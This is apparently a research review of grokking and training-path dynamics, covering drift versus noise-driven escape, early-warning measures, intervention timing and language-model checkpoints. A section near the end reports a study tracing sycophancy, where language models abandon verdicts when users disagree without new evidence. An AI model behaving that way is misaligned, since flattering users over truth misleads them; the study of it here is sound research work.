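In Kataria's networks, grokking times vary too little between seeds to fit a memoryless wait. Across ten settings with five seeds each, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean and at most 18%, whereas a memoryless wait would give about 100%. Kataria also fitted a Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), to the 356 runs with different settings, allowing for the effect of each setting on the time scale c. A shape k of 1 means a memoryless wait, and a larger k means that the chance of the test loss dropping rises with time. The fit gave k = 1.4, which Kataria takes as a sign that the transition speeds up once it has begun. But k = 1.4 implies a standard deviation of 72% of the mean, and a spread of 8% would need a k of about 15. The fitted value therefore probably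 reflects differences between settings that the model doesn't account for.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) supports steady drift more directly. It estimates a contraction rate for each run, which, according to the paper, determines how soon the run reaches the threshold for generalising. In one transformer, this rate varied by 14% between seeds, and its correlation with the grokking time was −0.81. But that result covers only 20 of 30 seeds. The other ten fitted the model poorly or did not generalise in time, and they may have involved something other than steady drift.

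Changing the noise gives another test. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the wait if the network is drifting steadily, but if noise has to carry it over a barrier, the wait grows exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* found the exponential pattern in small linear networks, using five learning rates and 50 seeds at each. The researchers deliberately trapped these networks in a poor state, so the result shows that noise can end such a plateau but leaves open whether it ends plateaus in ordinary training.

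Branching can test whether the wait is memoryless without relying on the shape of the whole distribution. Suppose the mean wait is 6,000 steps, and we copy runs still on the plateau at step 5,000 and train the copies with fresh noise. If the wait is memoryless, the copies will need another 6,000 steps on average. With the steady drift in the table, they will need only about 1,000.

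## Grokking: what changes before the test loss drops

In grokking, a network can fit its training data thousands of steps before it does well on new data, so researchers can examine its internals while its test loss is still high. Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022, after seeing it in small transformers that learned tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 97. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

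### The general algorithm grows during the plateau

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network adds. It was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. For a few frequencies k, the network converts each input a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. It then combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

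For the correct answer, every term equals 1. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer rarely scores well on all of them at once.

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could define progress measures, internal quantities that change while test accuracy is still flat. One is the test loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output, which falls as the general algorithm improves. Another is the training loss with those frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to rely on them. The network memorised its training data by about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the first measure fell and the second rose, while the ordinary test loss stayed high. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised component.

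That last stage matters because steady growth of the general algorithm can explain a jump in accuracy, but a sudden drop in test loss requires something that speeds up, such as the removal of the memorised component. Suppose the general algorithm gives the right answer a score g, and the memorised component gives one wrong answer a score m, which lies between 7 and 8 depending on the question. If g starts at 0 and rises by 1 every 1,000 steps, accuracy stays at zero until step 7,000 and reaches 100% by step 8,000. But the test loss, log(1 + e^(m−g)), falls steadily from about 7.5 at the start to 2.6 by step 5,000.

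Hidden progress does not appear in every task. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in networks trained on modular addition concentrated increasingly on single frequencies throughout the plateau. They also trained networks to judge whether a grid of up and down spins, a standard model of a magnet, is ordered or disordered. Those networks solve the task by computing the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, but their representation of the energy hardly changed on the plateau. Early in training, the weights mostly shrank towards zero together. In a network of ReLU neurons without biases, shrinking all weights by the same factor rescales the output without changing any predicted class, which may explain the lack of visible progress.

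The frequency measures only work if the experimenter already knows the algorithm. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used a more general measure. They projected the activity of the last hidden layer onto random directions and counted how many they needed for flat boundaries to separate the classes at least half the time. A lower count means the network has separated the classes more robustly. In modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, roughly 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test inputs came before test accuracy started to rise.

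By the same measure, the separation of the classes got worse during the plateau in a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits. The networks in this example start with weights more than four times the usual size and train on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They end at about 80% accuracy, although a much simpler method reaches nearly 98% on the same task. With normal starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the training recipe had damaged the network's representation, and that the late rise in accuracy was not a sign of better features.

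### Whether the network has to jump between basins

The progress measures suggest that grokking doesn't require a jump, although it is often described as one, in which the network stays in a basin of memorising solutions until it finds a way into the basin of the general one by chance. The memorised and general components both add to the output, so gradient descent can improve both at once. By the time the test loss drops, most of the general algorithm is already in place, and the training loss has stayed low throughout.

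One objection depends on how a basin is defined. If every network in a basin must use the same algorithm, a network that mixes memorisation with a half-built general algorithm belongs to neither basin, and it enters a new one whenever it gains or loses a component. If a basin is a connected region of low loss, as in most of the studies so far, one basin can contain the whole sequence. Lubana and colleagues found that curves of low loss can connect networks that rely on different features, so a continuous path does not mean that the algorithm stayed the same.

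A more substantial objection is that a steady average can hide abrupt changes in individual neurons. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes grokking as a transition between distinct phases. In two models, one of them modular arithmetic, the weight distribution first stays close to a single bell curve, then becomes a mixture in which some neurons are specialised to the task. After grokking, all the weights are specialised. In a first-order transition, two phases can coexist, and a system may have to cross a barrier between them. A later study looked for the proposed barrier and found none, so it is unclear whether the analogy extends to the barrier.

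For the later part of the plateau, Lin and Wang's branching experiment gives some evidence against a jump. The low barriers between their late copies and the undisturbed runs suggest that most of these runs had already settled into a basin while test accuracy was still low.

### Slow drift caused by weight decay

We can't tell from the shape of the learning curve why the test loss takes so long to drop, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) found this even in a simple model that they could solve exactly.

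Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, explain the wait by slow movement among solutions that all fit the training data. They study training with very small steps and weight decay of strength λ:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss. When λ is small, training has two stages:

1. The gradient of F is much larger than λw, so the weights move almost as they would without weight decay. They reach a surface of solutions that fit the training data, in a time that hardly depends on λ.
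2. On this surface the gradient of F is zero, and weight decay takes over. If it pushes the weights off the surface, the gradient pushes them back, so they slide along it towards smaller weights.

The second stage follows dw/dt = −λPw, where P keeps only the part of w that points along the surface. Since the speed is proportional to λ, the weights take time of order 1/λ to change substantially.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the training data require w₁ = 1 but don't depend on w₂. The test data require w₂ = 0, but it starts at 3. The first weight reaches 1 within a few units of time, while the second decays as w₂ = 3e^(−λt). With λ = 0.001, w₂ takes 693 units to halve, and the squared error it causes takes 2,303 units to fall to 1% of its starting value. The test error therefore keeps falling long after the model fits the training data, but it falls fastest at the beginning and looks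 like a plateau followed by a drop only on a logarithmic time axis. A sudden drop on a linear axis would require a more complicated loss surface or a score with a threshold.

Boursier and colleagues tested the theory by training a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half its entries. The complete table combined only three patterns. With λ = 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about t = 1, using more patterns than necessary. All but three of the patterns started to fade around t = 100, and by t = 10,000 the model had recovered the true table.

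The theorem proves that the weights get smaller but not that the test loss falls, which depends on whether smaller weights generalise better on the task. It also excludes classification problems in which the network can fit every example, because the weights would then grow without limit without weight decay. Modular addition is normally trained as such a problem, so the theorem doesn't cover the best-known example of grokking.

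The surface may contain several local minima of weight size, and different seeds may reach different ones. Where the theory applies, the drift is deterministic, so the point where a run first reaches the surface determines where it goes next. If the drift leads to a strict local minimum, the run has in effect committed to it by the time it fits its training data, long before its test loss drops.

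### Escape driven by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner, in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is stuck in a metastable state until SGD noise carries it over a barrier. Their model is a linear network with L layers of weights. For one mode of strength s, let u be the network's response. If the layers share the work equally, each contributes a weight of u^(1/L), and the loss with an L2 penalty of strength β is

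E(u) = ½(u − s)² + (Lβ/2)u^(2/L).

A small response u reduces the error by about su. With two layers, it also adds a penalty of βu. Both terms are proportional to u, so whichever is larger remains larger however small u is, and there is no barrier.

With three layers, the penalty is (3β/2)u^(2/3), which is larger than su when u is small enough. For s = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a response of 0.001 reduces the error term by 0.0008 but adds a penalty of 0.0015. A response of 0.1 reduces the error term by 0.075 and adds a penalty of 0.032. A large response would lower the loss, but the network has to pass through small ones that raise it.

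The saddle-node diagram plots the resting values of u against β. As in the chain of three weights, the learned state and the unstable state at the top of the hump merge and vanish when the penalty becomes too strong. For s = 0.8, this happens at β = 0.351. Between β = 0.295 and β = 0.351, the learned state still exists but has a higher loss than the zero state.

For a barrier of height ΔE, the average wait is approximately

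τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where the effective temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. To test this, Ersoy and Wiesner trained three-layer networks on data with two modes. From ordinary random weights, the networks learned both modes in about 10 epochs. When the researchers started them in a state that had learned only the stronger mode, they stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the other. From the zero state, they took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both.

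The wait depended on the learning rate as the formula predicts, but other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The paper gives the penalty as β = 0.32 and describes the fully learned state as the one with the lowest loss. According to its equations, the trapped state's loss is 0.020 lower than the learned state's at this penalty. The equations also give a barrier of 0.028, whereas the paper reports 0.003. One figure caption gives β = 0.03, at which the learned state would have the lower loss. The networks did escape the trapped state, but the diagram does not explain why they would leave a state with lower loss for one with higher loss.

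Another experiment was meant to reproduce the gap between training and test performance. With only 25 training examples, the trapped networks' test error took about 1,500 epochs to drop. Their training error dropped at the same time, whereas in ordinary grokking the network has already fitted its training data by then. The penalty, at 0.0025, was so weak that the equation for a single mode gives a barrier of only about 0.00000001. The networks may therefore have been slowly leaving an almost level region, with no significant barrier to cross.

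### Testing the two explanations

Slow drift and noise-driven escape make different predictions:

| | Slow drift | Noise-driven escape |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker weight decay | Longer wait | Lower barrier, so a shorter wait |
| No SGD noise | Little change | No escape |
| Lower learning rate | Steps increase in inverse proportion | Steps increase exponentially |
| Copies made on the plateau | Drop at similar times | Drop at widely scattered times |

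Weight decay distinguishes them most clearly. In the three-layer model, the barrier out of the zero state is about β³/(2s²) when the penalty β is small, so halving β reduces the barrier to an eighth and should shorten the wait. But Yang's transformers waited longer with weaker weight decay. If the wait scaled exactly as 1/λ, their wait at a weight decay of 1.0 would imply 89,000 steps at 0.1, but they took 147,000. Simple drift therefore predicts the right direction but underestimates the change. Lin and Wang also found that extra weight decay late in the plateau brought the drop forward. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract on three tasks including the magnet task and modular addition, reports that the wait appears to follow a power law over more than four orders of magnitude of weight decay.

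SGD noise isn't necessary for grokking either. Nanda and colleagues used all their training examples at every step, as did Lin and Wang, and their networks still generalised late.

Further evidence comes from *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), which trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 at six learning rates. The average wait rose roughly in inverse proportion to the learning rate, from about 200 steps at 0.01 to 2,700 at 0.001 and 136,000 at 0.00003. The noise formula requires the logarithm of the wait to rise linearly with the inverse of the learning rate, so the first two figures would imply more than 10⁴⁰ steps at 0.00003. The comparison is imperfect because the formula assumes ordinary SGD, and Xu used AdamW.

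AdamW's weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate. If drift determines the delay, the number of steps before generalisation should be a roughly constant multiple of 1/(ηλ). In Xu's main setting for addition, 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps and the networks generalised after about 2,900. In a much slower setting, it is 200,000 steps and they generalised after about 570,000. The multiple is about 2.9 in both cases, even though the slower networks had an extra layer. There were only two slow runs, but this agreement would be surprising if random escape caused the delay.

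The evidence therefore favours drift for modular arithmetic. Noise may still end a plateau in deep networks that get stuck in a poor state, as it did in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments.

Under either explanation, copies of a run on the plateau could differ mainly in timing. In the noise model, all copies eventually learn the mode if the learned state has a much lower loss. In the drift model, they should reach nearly the same point on the surface if the noise is weak.

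### Early-warning measures

If something inside the network changes before the test loss drops, it might serve as a warning. Xu's measure, the commutator defect, tests whether the order of two training steps matters. From the same weights, the experimenter takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point, the defect is

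D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

For small steps, the numerator is approximately η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the curvature matrices of the loss on each batch, so the defect is zero if the loss has no curvature. But the defect also depends on the size of the gradients. The numerator is proportional to that size and the denominator to its square, so if the gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the defect rises tenfold. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data, so memorisation alone may cause part of any rise.

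Xu tested six operations modulo 97, four of which led to grokking. An alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that generalised, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. At the lowest learning rate, it went off within the first 5% of the wait for generalisation.

The controls show that the alarm does not reliably predict grokking. In the two operations that never generalised, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold, well past the alarm's threshold of ten times its early value. It rose at least 500-fold in the runs that generalised, but the two groups overlapped early on and could be told apart only in hindsight. The defect also accelerated about as much in runs without weight decay that did not generalise. Xu acknowledges that the geometric measures, even combined, do not predict which operations will lead to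 grokking.

Raising the defect does not necessarily cause generalisation either. In 27 runs on modular arithmetic, Xu pushed the weights in directions associated with a high defect or in random directions, and neither affected how soon the networks generalised. Generalisation was delayed when Xu removed part of each gradient so that the weights moved mostly along the 16 main directions of an earlier run. Confining the weights entirely to those directions prevented generalisation, but so did confining them to 16 random directions.

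Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the measure to translating short commands into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm again usually came before generalisation, but its timing did not predict when the network would generalise. In three command-translation runs at the same learning rate, the alarm went off at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and the networks generalised at steps 1,800, 16,000 and 4,000 respectively. Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that the controls did not generalise, whereas a false positive would be an alarm in a run that never generalises. Adding noise sped up generalisation in both tasks, unlike in modular arithmetic.

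*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses a better test. It evaluates a different alarm on 17 new runs, five that grokked and 12 that did not, and reports both false alarms and lead times. It presents the alarm as a way to find periods worth inspecting, not as a decision rule. The sample is still small. Even if an alarm detected all five cases and never went off in the other 12, the 95% confidence intervals would include a detection rate as low as 48% and a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

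Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, looks for a warning in the gradients. The method places the components of a gradient on a random network of links and marks the largest 10% as active. Each active component passes part of its value to its neighbours, which may become active in turn, and Wang counts the resulting cascade of events. Repeating this for models with different numbers of weights N gives an exponent D, defined by

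largest cascade ∝ N^D.

Uncorrelated random gradients give D = 1. For networks learning addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before they generalised and 0.92 afterwards, so doubling the number of weights made the largest cascade about 2.2 times as large before the transition and 1.9 times as large after it. In models that never generalised, D stayed above 1. The D values of the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before the successful models' test accuracy rose.

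The crossing at D = 1 can't be used as a forecast, because it appears only after Wang aligns the runs by when they generalised. The early separation doesn't need this alignment, but D comes from a fit across models of several sizes, so a single run has no D. The unsuccessful models also covered a different range of sizes from the successful ones, which could account for part of the separation. Wang reports a crossing in the opposite direction for the XOR function, but that task has only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so it can't show a delay between memorising and generalising.

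### Same behaviour, different encodings

All networks that master modular addition reach the same solution in the behavioural sense, because they give the same answers, but they can encode it differently. Manning-Coe and colleagues kept the data, architecture and weight decay fixed and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights learned steadily, while those with large ones grokked. Both groups learned to compute energy in the magnet task and to use single frequencies in modular addition. On the study's concentration measure, where a neuron that uses one frequency scores about 0.5, the average was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

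The difference appeared when they set the smallest weights to zero. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks kept their accuracy after losing many more weights than the grokked ones could. In the most extreme case, which also used ten times the usual weight decay, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. This advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200 and did not appear in the magnet task, so it is not a general property of steady learning.

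These networks started from different weights, so the experiment shows that the encoding depends on the training recipe, but not that one checkpoint could lead to either encoding. Comparing frequencies is a more direct way to look for a choice. Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, which gives about 3.8 million possible sets of five, and Nanda and colleagues found that different seeds settle on different sets. If we count each set as a solution, a run may commit while the general algorithm is still forming, thousands of steps before its test loss drops. Lin and Wang's results for modular addition are consistent with this, since copies from well before the end of the plateau reached the same basin. However, Lin and Wang did not compare the copies' frequencies.

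## Changing training partway and tracking language-model checkpoints

A run that has committed reaches the same solution under ordinary noise, but a deliberate change to training might still lead it to a different one. Anyone who discovers a fault partway through a run would want to know how large that change has to be and how long it has to last.

### The intervention test

The test applies the same correction at different points in training:

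1. Save checkpoints from before, during and after the change in behaviour.
2. From each checkpoint, train one copy with the correction and one without it, for the same number of steps.
3. Remove the correction and keep training both copies.
4. Compare the copies when the correction ends and again at the end of training.

The double-well model shows why both comparisons are necessary. Suppose that x = 1 is a faulty solution and x = −1 the desired one, and that a correction of strength c pushes x downwards:

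dx/dt = x − x³ − c.

Without noise, an early checkpoint at x = 0.1 and a late one at x = 1 respond as follows:

| Correction | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 for 2 units of time | Ends at −1 | Falls to 0.60, then returns to 1 |
| c = 0.5 for 6 units of time | Ends at −1 | Ends at −1 |
| c = 0.3 for 6 units of time | Ends at −1 | Falls to 0.79, then returns to 1 |

The short, strong correction seems to help the late copy, but the gain disappears once the correction stops. The same correction succeeds if it lasts three times as long, so the late state can be reversed, but slowly. The weaker correction would fail however long it lasted, because the faulty state disappears only when the correction reaches c = 0.385, at a saddle-node bifurcation. An experimenter who tries only one strength and one duration can't tell whether a failed correction needed more time or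 was too weak to ever work.

### A video model that stops using the order of events

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Zekun Xu (2026) carried out the first half of this test on Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion weights that answers questions about videos. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to guess from the wording of the question and make little use of the video.

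To measure this shortcut, Xu shuffled the frames of each test video and recorded the share of questions on which the model's answer stayed the same. A model that picked one of the five options at random each time would score about 0.2, and one that ignored frame order completely would score 1. Some questions, such as what colour a car is, have the same right answer in any frame order, so a high score is not always a fault.

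In ordinary training, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 between steps 16 and 24. A second seed gave almost the same curve. Xu then returned to checkpoints from before, during and after the rise and trained each for 50 steps with a penalty on correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling:

| Start of the penalty | Score under the penalty |
|---|---|
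| Before the rise | 0.60 by the end |
| During the rise | About 0.74 to 0.78 |
| After the rise | About 0.78 to 0.88 |

The late copy started from a higher score, which accounts for part of the gap. It also moved less, by at most 0.13, compared with at least 0.15 for the early copy.

A 150-step run with the same penalty from the beginning shows that the shortcut can be reversed. The score first climbed to about 0.89, nearly as high as without a penalty, and later settled around 0.67. Fifty steps were therefore probably too few to show how the penalty could affect the score after the rise.

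This run also weakens the case for a critical window. A penalty applied from the first step failed to prevent the shortcut, but the same penalty prevented it when training resumed from a checkpoint before the rise. Zekun Xu trained only one run in each condition, so some of the difference between early and late penalties could be chance. Xu says the slow reversal resembles hysteresis but does not claim true hysteresis, which would require raising the penalty and then lowering it again. No run continued after the penalty ended, so it is unknown whether the improvement would have lasted.

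The penalty had a side effect as well. The reward was

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh,

where a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 for a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling. With λ = 1, a correct answer earns 1 if it depends on the order of the frames and 0 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model therefore does better to answer wrongly than to give a correct answer that shuffling would not change.

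| Penalty λ | Correct, changes after shuffling | Correct, stays the same | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| 1 | 14% | 47% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 55% |

Xu suggests that the penalty removed accuracy that came from the shortcut. But the model may also have lost accuracy on questions where the order of the frames didn't matter.

### High accuracy that disappears again

A network can also learn a task abruptly and then lose the ability to do it, even when the training procedure doesn't change. Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, trained small transformers to read a string of 11 bits and report, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. An answer counts as correct only if all 12 outputs are right (the first is always 0).

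Sixteen networks, trained on the same 1,280 examples with different starting weights and batch orders, all first reached 80% accuracy between epochs 65 and 337. Each later fell below 50% and climbed back above 80% at least once before epoch 600. The networks improved more gradually than the accuracy curve suggests, because a string counts as correct only if every output is right. Twenty epochs before first reaching 80%, the networks got 89% of individual outputs right but only 39% of whole strings.

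Ma calls the loss of accuracy a retreat. In another group of runs with the same training set, the retreat began at the far end of the string, where the answer depends on the most bits, and accuracy later returned from the near end outwards. Retreat was usually temporary, and only 38% of the runs in retreat at epoch 100 were still in retreat at epoch 150.

Networks trained on only 64 examples, by contrast, fitted every example but stayed confidently wrong on new strings, and their errors differed from network to network. Their outputs near the far end were right only half the time, although the 64 examples were enough to determine the rule by algebra. A single low score is therefore not enough to tell whether a network never learned the rule or has temporarily lost it.

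To test whether retreat is avoidable, Ma trained 90 pairs of networks. The two members of a pair had the same starting weights, data and batches, and were identical until they first reached 80% accuracy. From then on, one kept its learning rate and the other lowered it gradually to 2% of its original value. In 84 pairs the networks reached 80%:

| | Lowered rate: retreat | Lowered rate: no retreat |
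|---|---|---|
| **Constant rate: retreat** | 24 | 32 |
| **Constant rate: no retreat** | 5 | 23 |

With a constant learning rate, 56 networks retreated; with a lowered rate, 29 did. Among networks that retreated at only one of the two rates, 32 did so at the constant rate and 5 at the lowered rate. If lowering the rate had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. At the end of training, 79 networks were above 80% with the lowered rate and 59 with the constant rate, so at least 31 of the 56 that retreated at the constant rate must have recovered by then.

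Reaching 80% was therefore a sudden gain, but it did not commit a network to the accurate solution. Under a constant learning rate, a network that had just reached 80% had, on average, about a 0.70 (59/84) probability of ending with high accuracy. Individual runs may have had very different probabilities, but Ma did not test this by continuing several copies of the same run. The results with the lower learning rate also don't show that the networks had reached a more stable solution, since smaller steps make any solution harder to leave.

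A convolutional network learned the rule from fewer examples and kept it, so retreat is not inevitable in this task. Ma does not establish whether AdamW, the optimizer used for all these networks, causes the retreat.

Fine-tuning can cause a similar temporary loss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns new facts and its recall of old ones collapses. Recall then recovers, although training continues on the new facts alone, and only later declines for good. An experimenter who stopped at the collapse would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. A small model of memory reproduces the collapse, recovery and final decline. Fine-tuning shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which prevents recall but preserves their relative positions. Normalisation inside the network removes the shift once the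 model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the permanent loss.

### Removed features that grow back

If the training data still reward a feature, removing it once is not enough. Suppose a linear model predicts y = x₁ + 0.5x₂ from two independent inputs of equal variance, and an experimenter sets the weight on x₂ to zero. If training resumes, the weight returns as

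w₂(t) = 0.5(1 − e^(−t)),

so it has regained 63% of its value after one unit of time. There is only one solution, and training goes straight back to it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in networks with hidden layers. They studied spurious features, which help on the training data but have no real connection to the task, such as the background in a photo of a bird. In a simplified linear network, a removed feature began to grow back as soon as training resumed, and features more useful for prediction grew back faster. The feature came back in a different form, so a measurement of the original form could miss it. Trained image classifiers behaved similarly.

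Regrowth shows which solution the training data favour, but not whether the run had more than one available. A fairer test of commitment also changes the data so that they no longer favour that solution. Lubana and colleagues did this by fine-tuning networks on photos without the box that had indicated the label. Whether the networks stopped relying on the box depended on the learning rate.

### Critical learning periods

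*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, by Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), popularized the idea that early training has lasting effects. They trained classifiers on blurred images, much as a cataract blurs a child's vision, then switched to sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. When the blur had a fixed length but started at different times, the networks were most sensitive to it around epoch 30, and a late blur had little effect.

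The type of disturbance also mattered. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, perhaps because a network can learn from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found similar periods in networks without nonlinearities. These periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

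More recent evidence suggests that much of the damage is reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3% every epoch. After 140 epochs of blurred images, when training switched to sharp ones, the learning rate would be only 1.4% of its starting value. Resetting it to the starting value nearly closed the gap in accuracy. In a related experiment, where the networks first trained on only 1,000 images, the reset closed the gap completely.

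Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer, so the falling learning rate does not fully explain the effect. Overall accuracy can hide damage to part of the task. When Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes, the networks later tended to confuse those classes with others.

### Early checkpoints of language models

Developers have published training checkpoints for several language models, so researchers can compare early and late behaviour without training a model themselves. Most of these models have only one public run. With a single run, researchers can check whether an early measurement resembles the final one, but not whether copies of the early checkpoint would have ended up alike if trained separately.

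#### A wrong preference that every run outgrows

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models came to prefer the repeated name. The model with 160 million weights fell to 32% accuracy at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, even as its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Its accuracy later rose to almost 100%.

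The same dip appeared in all nine further runs that Dahiya and Blondin took from the PolyPythias collection, so the wrong preference was not an accident of one seed or a competing solution in which only some runs got stuck. It arose partly because attention heads that copy the repeated name developed before a head that suppresses it. When they transplanted the suppressing head's mature weights into the early checkpoint, the model gained 35% to 68% of the total improvement, depending on its size.

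#### Early circuits that change their members

Other abilities appear early and stay, but the parts of the network responsible for them change. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B". In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) looked for these heads at ten checkpoints of each of three models with about a billion active weights. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the correct position as to others.

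| Model | Heads in final circuit | Training needed to find about two-thirds of them | Overlap of first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 0.8% | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of heads that belong to both circuits divided by the number that belong to either. It can be low even if most of the final heads appear early, because other early heads may drop out. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the background level of attention to 3 times or less. In OLMo, no early head dropped out, so the low overlap came entirely from heads that joined later. With only three or four heads in the final circuit, one head changes these percentages considerably.

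A head that stops meeting the criterion may still contribute. Yongzhong Xu disabled groups of heads that had lost the induction pattern. Some now attended mainly to the first word-piece of the text and were no longer needed for induction. Others had switched to detecting repeated word-pieces, an earlier step in the same computation, and still contributed to it.

Attention sinks are heads that attend mainly to the first token. Their number grew from a handful to between 63 and 202, depending on the model, and no head stopped being a sink once it had become one. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same data, the share rose gradually. The OLMo checkpoints were about 5% of training apart, so the jump may have been much less sudden than it looks.

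A model can therefore acquire an ability early and keep it while the heads that implement it are still changing. An early checkpoint is useful for studying how the ability first arises, but a method that monitors or edits particular heads may need updating later in training.

#### When a model learns which opinions to yield to

Language models sometimes abandon an answer because the user disagrees, even when the user gives no new evidence. This is a form of sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) traces it through 741 checkpoints of 30 models, from early pretraining to the released versions. In each trial, the researchers describe an action and write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then expresses the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

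The sycophancy score is how much more often the model changes its verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. Most of the models showed sycophancy before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, after the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. Post-training raised the score in some models and lowered it in others.

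Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai therefore also measured the effect of the opposing opinion on each of 240 stories, which gives a map of where the model is vulnerable. To find out when the final map forms, they used earlier checkpoints to predict it and calculated

I = 1 − (error using the checkpoint's map) / (error without it).

Both predictions also use the answers the checkpoint gives without pressure. The value is 1 if the earlier map makes the prediction perfect and 0 if it does not improve it.

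In the three models the paper describes in most detail, the value of I never rose above 0.15 during pretraining. In two assistants built from OLMo-3 7B, it reached 0.53 and 0.89 after training on example answers, and 0.92 and 0.91 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A stable map can also still change later. In the K2-Horizon model, the map changed little between checkpoints late in pretraining, yet it predicted little about the released version.

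Models that shared a base but had different post-training yielded on different questions. In predicting where Tülu-3 8B would yield, using the checkpoint from its own training on answer pairs removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a related assistant built from the same base removed only 19%. An audit of one model is therefore a poor way to predict the weak points of related models.

Some of this pattern is expected, because a model has little time to change between a late checkpoint and the end of training. The base was also a better predictor, with I between 0.33 and 0.94, for five models that went directly from the base to reinforcement learning. The related assistants differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much noise alone would change the map. Measuring that would require repeating the same post-training from one base with different seeds.

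### Path dependence and AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call training path-dependent if small differences during training can lead to models that behave differently. If path dependence is strong early in training, p(k), the probability of ending in a given solution, already differs widely between runs at small k.

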